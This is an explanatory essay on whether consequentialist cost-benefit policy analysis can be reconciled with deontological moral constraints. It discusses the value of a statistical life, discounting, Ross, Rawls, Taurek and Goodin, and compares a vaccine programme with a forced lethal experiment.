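# Can Consequentialist Policy Analysis Be Reconciled with Moral Constraints?

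## What a policy analysis adds up and what moral constraints forbid

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis to compare policies before adopting one. An analyst estimates the effects of each available policy, puts a money value on the gains and losses, and compares the totals. In its basic form, the method counts only results. Most moral theories hold that results matter but that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result, such as killing one person to obtain organs for five others. The two ways of judging a policy often agree, but when they disagree, anyone who writes or assesses a policy analysis needs to know what the totals include and what the moral constraints forbid.

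### Consequentialism, utilitarianism and expected value

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act, rule or policy depends only on how good its results are. The definition leaves open what makes a result good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates this with the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist in form because rightness depends only on results.

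Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures results by the sum of everyone's well-being. It requires welfarism, the claim that only well-being makes results good, and a rule that adds up different people's well-being and gives equal gains equal weight. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, derives utilitarianism from consequentialism and welfarism alone. Strictly, the derivation also needs the adding rule, because a prioritarian can accept both claims but reject the simple sum, giving extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

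Utilitarians also disagree about what well-being is. For Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the best-known classical utilitarians, it was pleasure and the absence of pain; others identify it with the satisfaction of preferences. Some consequentialists are not welfarists, and count knowledge, or even ecosystems, as good in themselves. The Stanford entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. An objection to one claim, such as the claim that only pleasure has value, therefore need not count against most of the others. But an analyst who ranks policies by total well-being has accepted several contestable claims, including that one ought to choose the best option and that it makes no difference who gains.

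Nobody knows the results of a policy in advance, so a consequentialist has to decide whether to judge it by its actual or its likely results. In an example from the same entry, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. The purchase was wrong if judged by its actual result but right if judged by its likely results. David Cummiskey reports in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that most consequentialists judge an act by what the agent could foresee.

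The usual way to make this exact is expected value: the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible results. For an option x with n possible results,

EV(x) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each v is the value of one result, each p is the probability of that result if one chooses x, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, and that another has an even chance of saving 2,000 and an even chance of saving nobody. If value is simply the number of lives saved, both have an expected value of 1,000. The formula gives no credit for certainty.

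### How a cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis applies this reasoning in monetary terms. In *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law*, Zamir and Medina (2017) describe welfare economics, the branch of economics behind the method, as a consequentialist moral theory. They write that, at least in its basic form, it attributes no intrinsic value to prohibitions on harming people, lying or breaking promises.

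In the United States, federal agencies must carry out such an analysis for economically significant rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an Obama-era primer for those agencies, divides the work into nine steps. The agency explains why it needs to act, describes the baseline (what the world would look like without the policy) and sets a period over which to count effects. It then lists the alternatives, which should include not regulating. At a minimum, it should compare its preferred option with a stricter and a more lenient one. For each alternative, it estimates the effects and their timing, first in physical units such as premature deaths avoided or working days lost.

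The analyst then converts the effects into money. The value of an effect is the amount the people affected would pay to obtain it, or would require as compensation for accepting it. The primer recommends evidence from real choices, such as those workers and consumers make in markets, over answers in surveys.

For risks to life, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $9 million. US agencies used values from $5 million to $9 million when the primer appeared, but that range is now out of date. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks, and the primer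 warns against reading it as the price of any individual's life.

Some analysts prefer to count years of life rather than lives. If a rule protects people who have on average 40 years left to live, preventing one death counts as saving 40 life-years, and the analyst assigns a value to each year. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), which reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article, the economist W. Kip Viscusi values a year at $600,000 to $800,000, using death rates by industry and occupation and a 3% interest rate. Counting years can change how policies rank, because saving a person with ten years left counts for less than saving one with forty.

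Someone has to decide which effects to convert into money. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency was abandoning its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. This change removes the health effects of a given limit from the money total without changing the effects themselves.

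Gains and losses also arrive at different times, and analysts discount the later ones. With an annual discount rate r, a benefit of B dollars that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)ᵗ. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years has a present value of about $552,000 at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. The primer summarises the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, and calls for results at both 3% and 7%. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the office revised the circular in 2023 and set a default of 2%. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 has since revoked that revision and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental group EDGI.

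Finally, to deal with uncertainty, the analyst follows the primer's method and calculates the costs and benefits in a range of scenarios. The analyst reports the expected value as the central estimate, along with a range of plausible values. Unless a statute requires another approach, agencies should then select the alternative with the largest net benefits, while also considering who gains, who loses and any effects they could not price.

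### Constraints, options and special duties

Deontology is a family of theories which deny that results alone determine what is right. These theories typically add one or more of constraints, options and special duties to the promotion of good results.

A constraint is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would produce the best result. In *Deontology*, the philosopher Piers Rawling describes an angry mob that will kill many innocent people unless you kill one innocent person yourself. A consequentialist might argue that the lives saved outweigh the life taken, while a deontologist might well answer that you should not kill the innocent person, regardless of the consequences. A constraint against killing differs from the goal of having as few killings as possible, because it can forbid you to kill one person even when that is the only way to stop other people from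 committing several killings of the same kind.

An option is a moral permission to do less than the best, usually because doing the best would be too great a sacrifice for the agent. In Rawling's example, you may spend a weekend being lazy, even though spending it on good deeds would be admirable. Simple consequentialism does not allow options, because it always requires the best available act.

Special duties are owed to particular people because of a relationship or something the agent has done, such as making a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a common view that a parent may save his or her own child even if that means not saving two other children. Similarly, the US primer directs agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally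 would need a further argument for that rule.

Of the three, constraints cause the most difficulty for policy analysis, because they can forbid the option it ranks highest. The difficulty depends on how strong the constraints are. Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be broken. Moderate deontology, also called threshold deontology, is the view that constraints bind until the good at stake reaches a certain amount, called the stakes threshold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may not torture an innocent man to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers.

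According to Rawling, the absolutist holds that the reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong, while the moderate holds that it is finite but stronger than the value of the life alone would warrant. The moderate therefore still disagrees with the consequentialist, who thinks that saving two lives is enough to justify killing one person, other things being equal.

### Two programmes with the same total

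Consider a government that can choose between two health programmes of equal cost. Programme A vaccinates a population against a deadly disease. The vaccine saves 1,000 people but kills 10 through a rare side effect. Programme B also saves 1,000 people, with a treatment that researchers can develop only by forcing 10 people into a lethal experiment.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
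| Deaths caused | 10 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 990 | 990 |
| How the ten die | A rare side effect of the vaccine | A lethal experiment, against their will |
| Could the programme save the 1,000 if the ten were absent? | Yes | No |

The programmes have the same total when lives are summed, and converting the lives into money at a standard rate does not distinguish them either. At $9 million per statistical life, each programme yields a net benefit of $8.91 billion before its running costs.

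A defender of the sum can reply that it is incomplete. Forced experiments would spread fear and destroy trust in doctors, and a full analysis would count those losses against Programme B. That is surely right in any real case. But on this reply, whether the experiment is wrong depends on whether people find out about it, and we can stipulate, as philosophers do in the organ case, that it stays secret.

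An economist might object instead that the value of a statistical life applies only to small risks. The ten people in Programme B face near-certain death, and perhaps no amount of money would compensate them, in which case the money totals differ. This is a fair point about method, but it does not capture the moral complaint against Programme B. Suppose Programme A vaccinates a million people and Programme B draws its ten subjects by lottery from the same million. Each person's risk beforehand is then 1 in 100,000 under either programme, so the standard calculation prices the two alike. Yet few people would think the lottery made the experiment acceptable.

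Judging by their reactions to two well-known cases with the same structure, most people would judge the programmes very differently. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In Transplant, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy patient for his organs. Each choice saves a net four lives. Yet the Stanford entry on deontology reports that most people regard diverting the trolley as permissible, while everyone condemns the surgeon.

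One explanation is that the surgeon uses the victim. The five patients could not survive without his body, whereas the five workers would survive even if nobody were on the siding. The last row of the table applies the same test to the two programmes. Another explanation is that officials in Programme B intend to put ten people through a lethal procedure, while officials in Programme A foresee deaths that they would gladly avoid.

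The parallel is imperfect in one respect. Diverting a trolley redirects an existing danger, which some deontologists think is why it is permissible, but a vaccine's side effect is a new danger. On their view, Programme A needs another justification, for example that the people who bear the risk also stand to gain from the protection.

### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about such cases can easily confuse three questions. One is whether results matter at all. If they did not, the prospect of saving 1,000 people would be no reason to vaccinate anyone. Few people would accept that, though Rawling notes that some deontologists might deny that making the world better is even one moral goal among others.

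The comparison of the two programmes also bears on a separate question, whether only results matter. Someone can give the 1,000 lives full weight and still think Programme B wrong. An absolutist about such experiments would reject it however many lives it saved for each one it took. Before reaching a verdict, a moderate deontologist has to say how high the stakes must be to justify the killing, since Programme B saves a hundred people for each one it kills.

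A method that counts only results may still serve a moral theory that counts more, because a procedure for making decisions can differ from a standard of rightness. Consequentialists rely on this difference when, as Cummiskey explains, they usually advise people to follow ordinary moral rules rather than calculate each time, because constant calculation has bad results. Similarly, someone who accepts constraints could use cost-benefit analysis to rank only the policies that violate none of them. American agencies already work under a limit of this form, the instruction to maximise net benefits unless a statute requires another approach. Where the law forbids forced experiments, an agency has no reason to calculate the net benefits of Programme B. But the agency has to learn from the law, or from moral argument, that the option is forbidden, because the figure is 990 for both programmes.

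## Why results count in any plausible moral theory

Someone can think Programme B wrong and still accept that the totals in a policy analysis matter morally. Few moral philosophers, and none of the best-known critics of utilitarianism, deny that these totals matter.

### What Rawls did and did not claim

Rawls (1999) wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that any ethical doctrine worth considering takes consequences into account when judging what is right, and that one which ignored them "would simply be irrational, crazy". People often quote him on this point because his theory of justice is probably the most influential modern alternative to utilitarianism.

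In context, Rawls's remark is narrower than it sounds. He classes utilitarianism as a teleological theory, one that defines the good independently of the right and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. He calls every other theory deontological, including his own, justice as fairness. He adds the remark in a parenthesis to clarify that "deontological" does not mean "without regard to consequences", and he offers no argument for it there.

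Nobody could apply Rawls's theory of justice without facts about results. The theory allows economic and social inequalities only if they are in everyone's interests, and to find out whether a tax reform passes that test, one has to know what it would do to people. Rawls does not claim, however, that consequences settle what is right. He holds that the rights secured by justice are not subject to "the calculus of social interests", and that the question of how to achieve the greatest net balance of satisfaction never arises in his theory.

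Rawls also denies that every result counts. Some people may take pleasure in discriminating against others. A utilitarian has to weigh that pleasure with every other pleasure, and can reject it only because of its wider effects. Rawls gives it no weight, because people can obtain it only by violating justice. Cost-benefit analysts who value effects by what people would pay face the same choice, since some people might pay to keep a minority out of their neighbourhood.

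### Ross's list of duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave results a more definite place. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he proposed seven basic duties:

- fidelity: keeping one's promises, including implicit ones
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude: repaying people who have helped one
- justice: bringing people's happiness into line with what they deserve
- beneficence: improving the condition of other people
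- self-improvement: improving one's own character
- non-maleficence: not harming others

Ross called these duties prima facie. *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2023) explains that each duty always has some moral weight, but none always has priority over the rest. Ross's theory is pluralist because it has several basic duties, including the duty to promote good results.

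The duties have different sources. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of university notes, fidelity and reparation stem from one's own earlier actions, gratitude from the earlier actions of others, and beneficence from the possibility of improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics gives an example of a reason that comes from the past. If I agree on Monday to meet you for lunch on Tuesday, the agreement itself gives me a reason to turn up, apart from any good the lunch will do. A consequentialist would reply that keeping promises helps people trust each other, which has good results.

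According to an encyclopedia entry on deontology, Ross's duties of beneficence and self-improvement are consequentialist, but they do not make his whole theory consequentialist. When duties conflict, Ross weighs them by intuition in the circumstances rather than asking which act would produce the most good. He thought it wrong to break a promise for a slightly better result, but allowed that a much better result might justify breaking it.

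The theory gives an analyst no weights for balancing duties. Rawls discusses this feature of such theories, using fair wages as one example. Skill, effort, the hazards of the job and need all have some claim, but people with more ability and education tend to stress skill and training, while people without them stress need. Officials who balance duties by intuition may likewise be suspected of choosing weights that favor their own interests. Pluralism can still address this problem because, as Rawls notes, a pluralist theory can include rules for which principle takes priority.

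### Four arguments for counting results

Ross thought that his basic duties were self-evident. Anyone who doubts that beneficence is one of them can consider some arguments.

Suppose a health ministry can send a shipment of medicine by either of two routes, at the same cost. The medicine will save 100 people if it goes by the coastal route, and the same 100 plus 50 others if it goes by the inland route. No promise or right favours either route. Surely the ministry should choose the inland one, and the only reason to do so is that it would save 50 more people. If results did not matter, the ministry could just as well choose the coastal one.

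It is hard to see how a plausible theory could reject this conclusion, but it is modest. The inland route is better for 50 people and worse for nobody, so the ministry does not have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The example does not show that the ministry should save 150 people rather than 100 others.

Easy rescues support a similar conclusion. A man sees a child drowning and can save her by pressing an alarm that summons a lifeguard. Pressing it requires no sacrifice from him, harms nobody and breaks no promise. He has reason to press it because she will otherwise die, and he would not have that reason if she were only diving for coins. Cullity describes a common-sense view on which morality requires us to help others when doing so does not significantly reduce our own welfare overall, and otherwise leaves the choice to us. Cullity adds that common sense alone is not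 a strong defence. A strict libertarian might deny that the man has any duty to press the alarm. But the argument requires only that he has some reason to press it, which is much harder to deny.

Many duties also cannot be stated without mentioning effects. A doctor cannot follow a duty not to harm her patients unless she knows what her drugs do to them. A company that has polluted a river cannot make reparation until it knows what the people downstream have lost. Ross traced the citizen's duty to obey the law partly to beneficence, because laws serve the general good. A policy analyst can therefore use estimates of deaths and injuries both to calculate the total and to find out whether a policy harms anyone.

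This is a weaker argument, however, for giving good results a weight of their own. The doctor's duty limits what she may do to her patients but does not require her to reduce the amount of harm in the world. According to the encyclopedia entry on deontology, most ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against lying, command or forbid a kind of act without mentioning any end.

The last argument starts from moderate deontology, on which one may perhaps torture an innocent man to save a thousand people but not to save two. Only the stakes differ between the two cases, so the lives at stake must have moral weight, or the constraint could never give way. An absolutist will reject the premise. Contractualists, who judge acts by rules that nobody could reasonably reject, can accept it but explain it differently. The same entry describes their view that a nation facing nuclear destruction may make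 an exception to the rule against torture, because it would be unreasonable to expect each person to accept an absolute rule that destroys nearly everything people value. This explanation considers what would happen to each individual, not the total across people. The argument therefore gives results some weight without requiring that they be added up across people.

### Beneficentrism

The utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks other theories can share a stronger claim, which he calls beneficentrism. His blog post *Beneficentrism* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2021) defines it as the view that "promoting the general welfare is deeply important". The revised version, *Beneficentrism* (2022), stresses that this includes helping people who are distant or different from us.

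A beneficentrist can accept constraints, care about things other than welfare, favour friends and family, and deny that anyone must do the most good possible. Chappell argues that almost all the important practical implications of utilitarianism follow from this weaker view, because we can do so much good so easily, for example by giving 10% of our income to the most effective charities. If he is right, rejecting utilitarianism gives an analyst little reason to neglect a policy's benefits.

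The position appeals to some people who are not philosophers. Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025) quotes the policy writer Matthew Yglesias, who thinks it deals with "95 percent of what trips people up about utilitarianism". He says people may care more about their fellow citizens than about foreigners, as long as they care to some degree about everyone.

The four arguments do not quite establish beneficentrism, the view that the general welfare is deeply important and that it matters how many people are affected. Chappell defends it mainly by saying that he cannot see how anyone could deny it and keep "basic moral decency". *In defence of moral laxity* (Love of All Wisdom, 2024) does deny it, arguing that we are obliged to benefit only those we are directly engaged with, such as family, friends and co-workers. Helping anyone else is supererogatory (good but beyond what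 duty requires). But the post also accepts a duty not to cause certain harms to strangers, so effects on them still count. Its argument also applies less to governments than to private donors, since a government already has a relationship with the citizens its policies affect.

### Taurek's objection to counting numbers

Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the number of people one can save is not in itself a reason to save them rather than others. In his main example, taken from Philippa Foot, you own a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Most people think you ought to save the five, other things being equal.

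Taurek asks you to imagine that the one person is David, whom you know and like. Many people think you may then give David the drug. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that you had an obligation to prevent them, merely liking David could hardly cancel that obligation. If the five already had a contract with you for the drug, preferring David would not release you from it. Taurek infers that you had no obligation to save the five in the first place.

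Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. If you told David that five deaths were worse than one, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and no single person suffers all five of the other deaths. Taurek thinks pain works the same way, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine. If Taurek had no special concern for any of the six, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance.

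Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from what David may do to what you ought to do. In Parfit's version of the case, the choice is between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm may perhaps save it and let the other stranger die, but it does not follow that a third person, who would not be giving up an arm, may do the same. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, grants that losses *to* people do not sum, but argues that the loss *of* people matters too, and that numbers are therefore always relevant and sometimes decisive.

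Taurek's own position allows results to count. He would toss a coin to decide whom to save, and he explicitly sets aside the option of saving nobody. He also accepts that people who share a rescue service could agree in advance to have it save the greater number, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved.

In *Save the Five*, Zach Barnett develops a related argument, whose main premise is that we should improve a person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. Suppose an unseen die roll will send one of six people to a small island and the other five to a bigger one, and you must choose now where to send the only rescue ship.

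1. Consider person 1 alone. You can arrange a rescue that succeeds only if the die shows 1, or one that succeeds only if it shows some other number. The chances of survival are 1/6 and 5/6, so you should choose the latter.
2. The same reasoning applies to each of the other five people, and what you choose for one does not affect the rest.
3. Making the better choice for all six is equivalent to sending the ship to the bigger island, which saves five people.

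The argument does not rely on the claim that five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Taurek could reply that it no longer applies once the rescuer knows who is on which island. Barnett asks what sort of knowledge could make that difference. A name or a social security number seems too trivial. Knowing the six people's lives in detail might be enough, but then Taurek's view would apply only to people the rescuer knows well. Officials mostly make policy for strangers, so the numbers would still count in most of their decisions.

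The number of people we can save may matter morally without always requiring us to save the larger group. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Rob Lawlor thinks that the numbers count, but that it may still be right to toss a coin to decide whether to save a group of 1,000,000 people or another group of 1,000,001, because giving everyone an equal chance may be worth more than saving one more life.

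### Foot and the Kantians on good outcomes

Foot herself argued in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985) that we can speak of good states of affairs within the virtue of benevolence, but can't use them as an outside standard for judging the other virtues. A benevolent official can hope that as many patients as possible survive. But if justice forbids the forced experiment in Programme B, Foot would deny that an official who refuses it is giving up a morally better outcome to follow a rule. Barnett lists Foot with Peter Geach, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Richard Kraut as philosophers who share Taurek's doubt about calling one outcome simply better than another. Foot's objection counts against making results the measure of all morality, but the benevolent official still has good reason to care how many patients survive.

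Kantians object to treating the value of persons as an amount to increase. According to the encyclopedia entry on deontology, saying that human life has intrinsic value implies that we should respect the people who exist and those who will, not that we should maximise the population. Kant held that persons have a dignity "beyond all price", and that the right response to dignity is respect. This is a serious objection to adding up lives as if they were goods. But it would be strange to respect people without caring whether they lived or died, and the entry also mentions duties to protect the innocent and to rescue people in distress.

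### How philosophers divide

The most recent PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers took place in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,741 respondents to a question about normative theories:

| Theory | Accept or lean toward it | Accept or lean toward it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

The other 34% or so endorsed more than one theory or gave some other answer. No theory has a majority, and most respondents do not call themselves consequentialists. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the figures may not be representative.

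Two other questions come closer to testing whether respondents think results matter, which this one did not do. In the trolley case, 63% favoured diverting the trolley to save five people, though this would kill one, and 13% opposed it. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, 22% favoured pushing him and 56% opposed it. So at least 700 respondents must have favoured diverting the trolley without favouring the push. The natural explanation is that they think the number of people saved matters, but other things do too.

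### What the arguments leave open

Even if all these objections are right, we still have a reason to support a policy if it would save people from death or injury, and a reason to oppose it if it would kill or injure people. This is a modest claim, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes much more.

Consequentialist policy analysis assumes that one should choose the policy with the greatest net benefit, which doesn't follow from having a reason to do good. Someone can think that the man must press the alarm and still deny that he must give away most of his income. Rawls thinks it would be a coincidence if just institutions produced the most good.

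The arguments also don't justify unlimited aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across people so that enough small ones can outweigh any large one. Nobody loses in the medicine case. Barnett's argument favours saving five people over one, but each of the six stands to lose the same thing and has the same chance beforehand. One could accept both arguments and still deny that any number of cured headaches could make up for a death.

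Ranking options by expected value also needs a separate defence. In the medicine and alarm cases, everyone knows what each choice will bring about. But suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 people, while another has an even chance of saving 2,200 or nobody. The second has the higher expected value, at 1,100 lives. A cautious official who prefers the first can accept all four arguments without contradiction, because they don't establish how much weight to give to the possibility of saving nobody.

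## Finding the constraints that apply to a policy, and whether they bind governments

To find out whether a policy breaks a constraint, an analyst must ask how the harm comes about, whether the people who suffer it agreed to the risk, and what the government already owes them. Programme A (the vaccine) and Programme B (the forced experiment) are useful test cases because their totals are the same.

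### Does the policy do harm or allow it?

Most deontologists think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. It is worse to push a man into a river than to leave him there after he has fallen in, even if he drowns either way.

Lee (2011), in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, points out that this distinction does not match the one between acts and omissions, although people often describe it that way. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and fails to brake kills by omission. A doctor who turns off a ventilator at her patient's request acts, but many people would say that she lets the disease kill him. Lee instead uses Philippa Foot's test of whether we started the sequence of events that kills people or only let it continue.

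Both programmes do harm by Foot's test, because the government starts the sequence that kills the ten. If it adopted neither, it would only be allowing a disease to kill 1,000 people. A strict rule against doing harm would therefore forbid both the vaccine and the experiment. Anyone who accepts the vaccine but rejects the experiment has to find some other difference between them.

The test becomes unclear when a government withdraws protection. Suppose a ministry has supplied a vaccine for twenty years and then stops paying for it, and 200 people die of the disease. Cutting the budget was an act, but it removed only the ministry's own help, which looks like allowing harm. Seizing doses that people had bought for themselves would have been much closer to killing them. If the ministry had banned private sales for those twenty years, leaving people no other supplier, it is hard to say whether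 the cut would count as killing them or allowing them to die.

### Is the harm a means or a side effect?

According to the doctrine of double effect, we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even if it would be wrong to intend that harm as a means. The harm must still be proportionate to the good we achieve. A vaccine that killed ten people and saved eleven might fail this condition.

The ten deaths in Programme A are a side effect. Programme B seems to use the ten people as a means, but its defenders could argue that their deaths, too, are only a side effect. The researchers need to experiment on ten people, but they don't need anyone to die and would be delighted if all their subjects survived.

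This is a difficulty for the doctrine, because the surgeon in Transplant could also say that he wants the organs and would be glad if the patient somehow lived without them. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) proposed solving it by asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in something in order to benefit from their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. By this test, Programme B uses its subjects, whatever the researchers hope will happen to them.

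Vaccine trials are a harder case. Researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, and compare how many in each group fall ill. If nobody in the placebo group caught the disease, the researchers could not tell whether the vaccine works, so they depend on some people getting sick. Most people accept such trials, presumably because the researchers do not cause the infections and the volunteers have agreed to take part.

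### Have the people harmed consented?

People can release others from many constraints by consenting. A surgeon may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation. Consent counts for much less if the patient did not understand the risks or had no real chance to refuse.

The subjects of Programme B are forced into the experiment, so consent cannot justify it. Whether consent can justify Programme A depends on facts that the death toll does not include. If clinics tell adults about the side effect and let them decline, the ten accepted a risk of death in exchange for protection. They did not agree to die, but they have a weaker complaint than people whom the government forced to have the injection. (Whether imposing a small risk breaks a constraint at all is a separate problem.) If vaccination is compulsory, the government needs another justification, such as the danger that unvaccinated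 people pose to others. Young children cannot consent, so their parents have to decide for them.

Governments can rarely ask everyone a policy affects for consent, and voting or using public services is weak evidence that a citizen has given it. Nagel (1978), in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, calls it "a desperate measure" to attribute consent on such grounds to everyone who pays income tax or gets drafted. It is also not enough that people would have agreed if asked. That may be good evidence that the policy benefits them, but the analyst should then say that the benefit, rather than consent, justifies the policy.

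### Is a right, a promise or a special duty at stake?

An analyst can start with legal rights, because a constitution or statute usually states them. Moral rights are harder to list, but they matter too, because the law has sometimes permitted grave wrongs such as slavery. On almost any view, Programme B violates its subjects' rights to life and to control over their own bodies. Programme A arguably violates nobody's rights if people can refuse the vaccine.

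Promises are easy to overlook. Suppose the ministry persuaded people to join Programme A by promising to compensate anyone the vaccine injured. It then owes money to the families of the ten, and cannot drop the payments just because its budget shrinks. Likewise, a government that promised to keep census answers confidential has a reason not to give them to the police, even if they would help solve some crimes.

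Special duties can count in favour of a policy as well as against it. A government has a duty to protect its citizens, and in Programme B both the ten subjects and the 1,000 patients are citizens. Lee argues that a duty to protect someone is separate from the duty not to harm her. If I owe you money and steal from you instead of repaying you, I break the duty not to steal and still owe you the money. If Lee is right, the government's duty of protection adds nothing to the objection to killing the ten, but it does add to the case for saving the 1,000. A private research team would have no such duty to the patients. Someone might therefore think that a government has more reason than a private team to carry out Programme B, so it matters whether constraints bind governments as they bind everyone else.

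### Goodin's case for utilitarian officials

Goodin (1995) argues in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* that the features that make utilitarianism unattractive in private life make it suitable for public officials. We expect an official to think about consequences, though we would not want a friend to calculate the results of every kindness. A civil servant should feed her own children at home, but she would abuse her office by feeding them first when distributing disaster relief.

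Goodin's main argument is about what officials know. Private persons usually know a good deal about their own circumstances, while officials mostly know averages and totals and have to act through general rules. Officials can be confident that compulsory seat belts will prevent more deaths than they cause. They also know that belts will trap a few people in burning cars who would otherwise have been thrown clear, but they cannot exempt these people because they cannot know who they will be.

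Goodin infers that officials should choose general rules by their results, rather than calculating afresh in each case. He thinks this removes most conflicts with constraints. Critics often object that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Goodin replies that a policy of punishing innocent people would defeat itself, because people have less reason to obey the law if obeying it does not protect them from punishment. If officials made exceptions in secret and were found out, people would stop relying on the rules. He admits a secret exception could still be worth the risk in an extreme case, and suspects that the utilitarian answer would then be correct.

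Goodin (1998), in *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, extends the view to citizens and voters, who also act in a public capacity.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, doubts that Goodin knows much about public choice theory, which treats officials as people with interests of their own. Goodin claims, for instance, that officials plan further ahead than individuals do. If officials plan only as far as the next election, it would be dangerous to let them override constraints whenever they judge that the general good requires it. But a utilitarian can accept this point, because it is a prediction about results.

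Another objection is that Goodin's argument from ignorance proves less than it seems to. Officials who draft a seat-belt law don't know whom it will kill, but they do know that the deaths will be a side effect of holding people in their seats. Officials who drafted a general law permitting forced experiments would know that it worked by using people, even if they didn't know which people. Constraints can therefore apply to general rules as well as to individual acts.

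### Sunstein and Vermeule on capital punishment

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the American legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) challenge the idea that it is worse for a government to do harm than to allow it. They ask us to assume that each execution deters several murders. Many opponents of the death penalty would say that a state that executes a murderer kills someone, while a state that refuses only fails to prevent other people from killing.

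Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government cannot avoid acting. It must have some policy on murder, and leaving out the death penalty is as much a choice as including it. They compare this to a court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air. The court acts by refusing, because its refusal gives the factory a right to pollute.

They add that the usual reasons for excusing omissions do not apply to governments. An individual can object that a duty to prevent every harm would leave her no life of her own, but a government has no private life to protect, and it has a duty to shield people from violence. They also note that most deontologists let constraints give way when enough lives are at stake, and they think the stakes are plausibly high enough if each execution prevents about eighteen murders. Capital punishment would then be obligatory.

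The figure of eighteen comes from Hashem Dezhbakhsh and colleagues, who analysed data from 1977 to 1996 for 3,054 American counties. Sunstein and Vermeule cite other estimates of fourteen and five, and a study by Joanna Shepherd that found deterrence in only six of the 27 states that had restored the death penalty. They do not vouch for any of these results and ask sceptics to accept them for the sake of argument.

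The evidence did not hold up. Richard Berk had already found that removing Texas from one of the data sets severely weakened the apparent deterrent effect. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers reported in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* that small changes in method could make such effects disappear, or turn an estimated fall in murders into a rise. Sunstein himself wrote with Wolfers in the *Washington Post* in 2008 that the accumulated data did not establish a deterrent effect. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a committee of the US National Research Council went further, concluding that existing studies cannot establish whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or leaves them unchanged, and advising against using them to make policy. The studies did not account for the effects of other punishments, such as life imprisonment without parole, and relied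 on implausible assumptions about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution.

The moral argument is conditional, so it still holds without its best-known example. It would also apply to road safety or air pollution, where there is much better evidence that a stricter rule would save lives.

### Replies to Sunstein and Vermeule

Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special moral duties but denies that these duties make failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. She imagines a mother who does not protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who then murders the child. The mother had a duty to act and may be guilty of a serious crime, but unless she wanted the child to die, she has not done the same thing as someone who kills on purpose.

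Lee thinks this does not settle the matter. Even if one purposeful killing is worse than one death that the state merely foresees, it might not be worse than eighteen such deaths. To rule out the execution, Steiker needs a constraint that forbids purposeful killing even when it would prevent more deaths.

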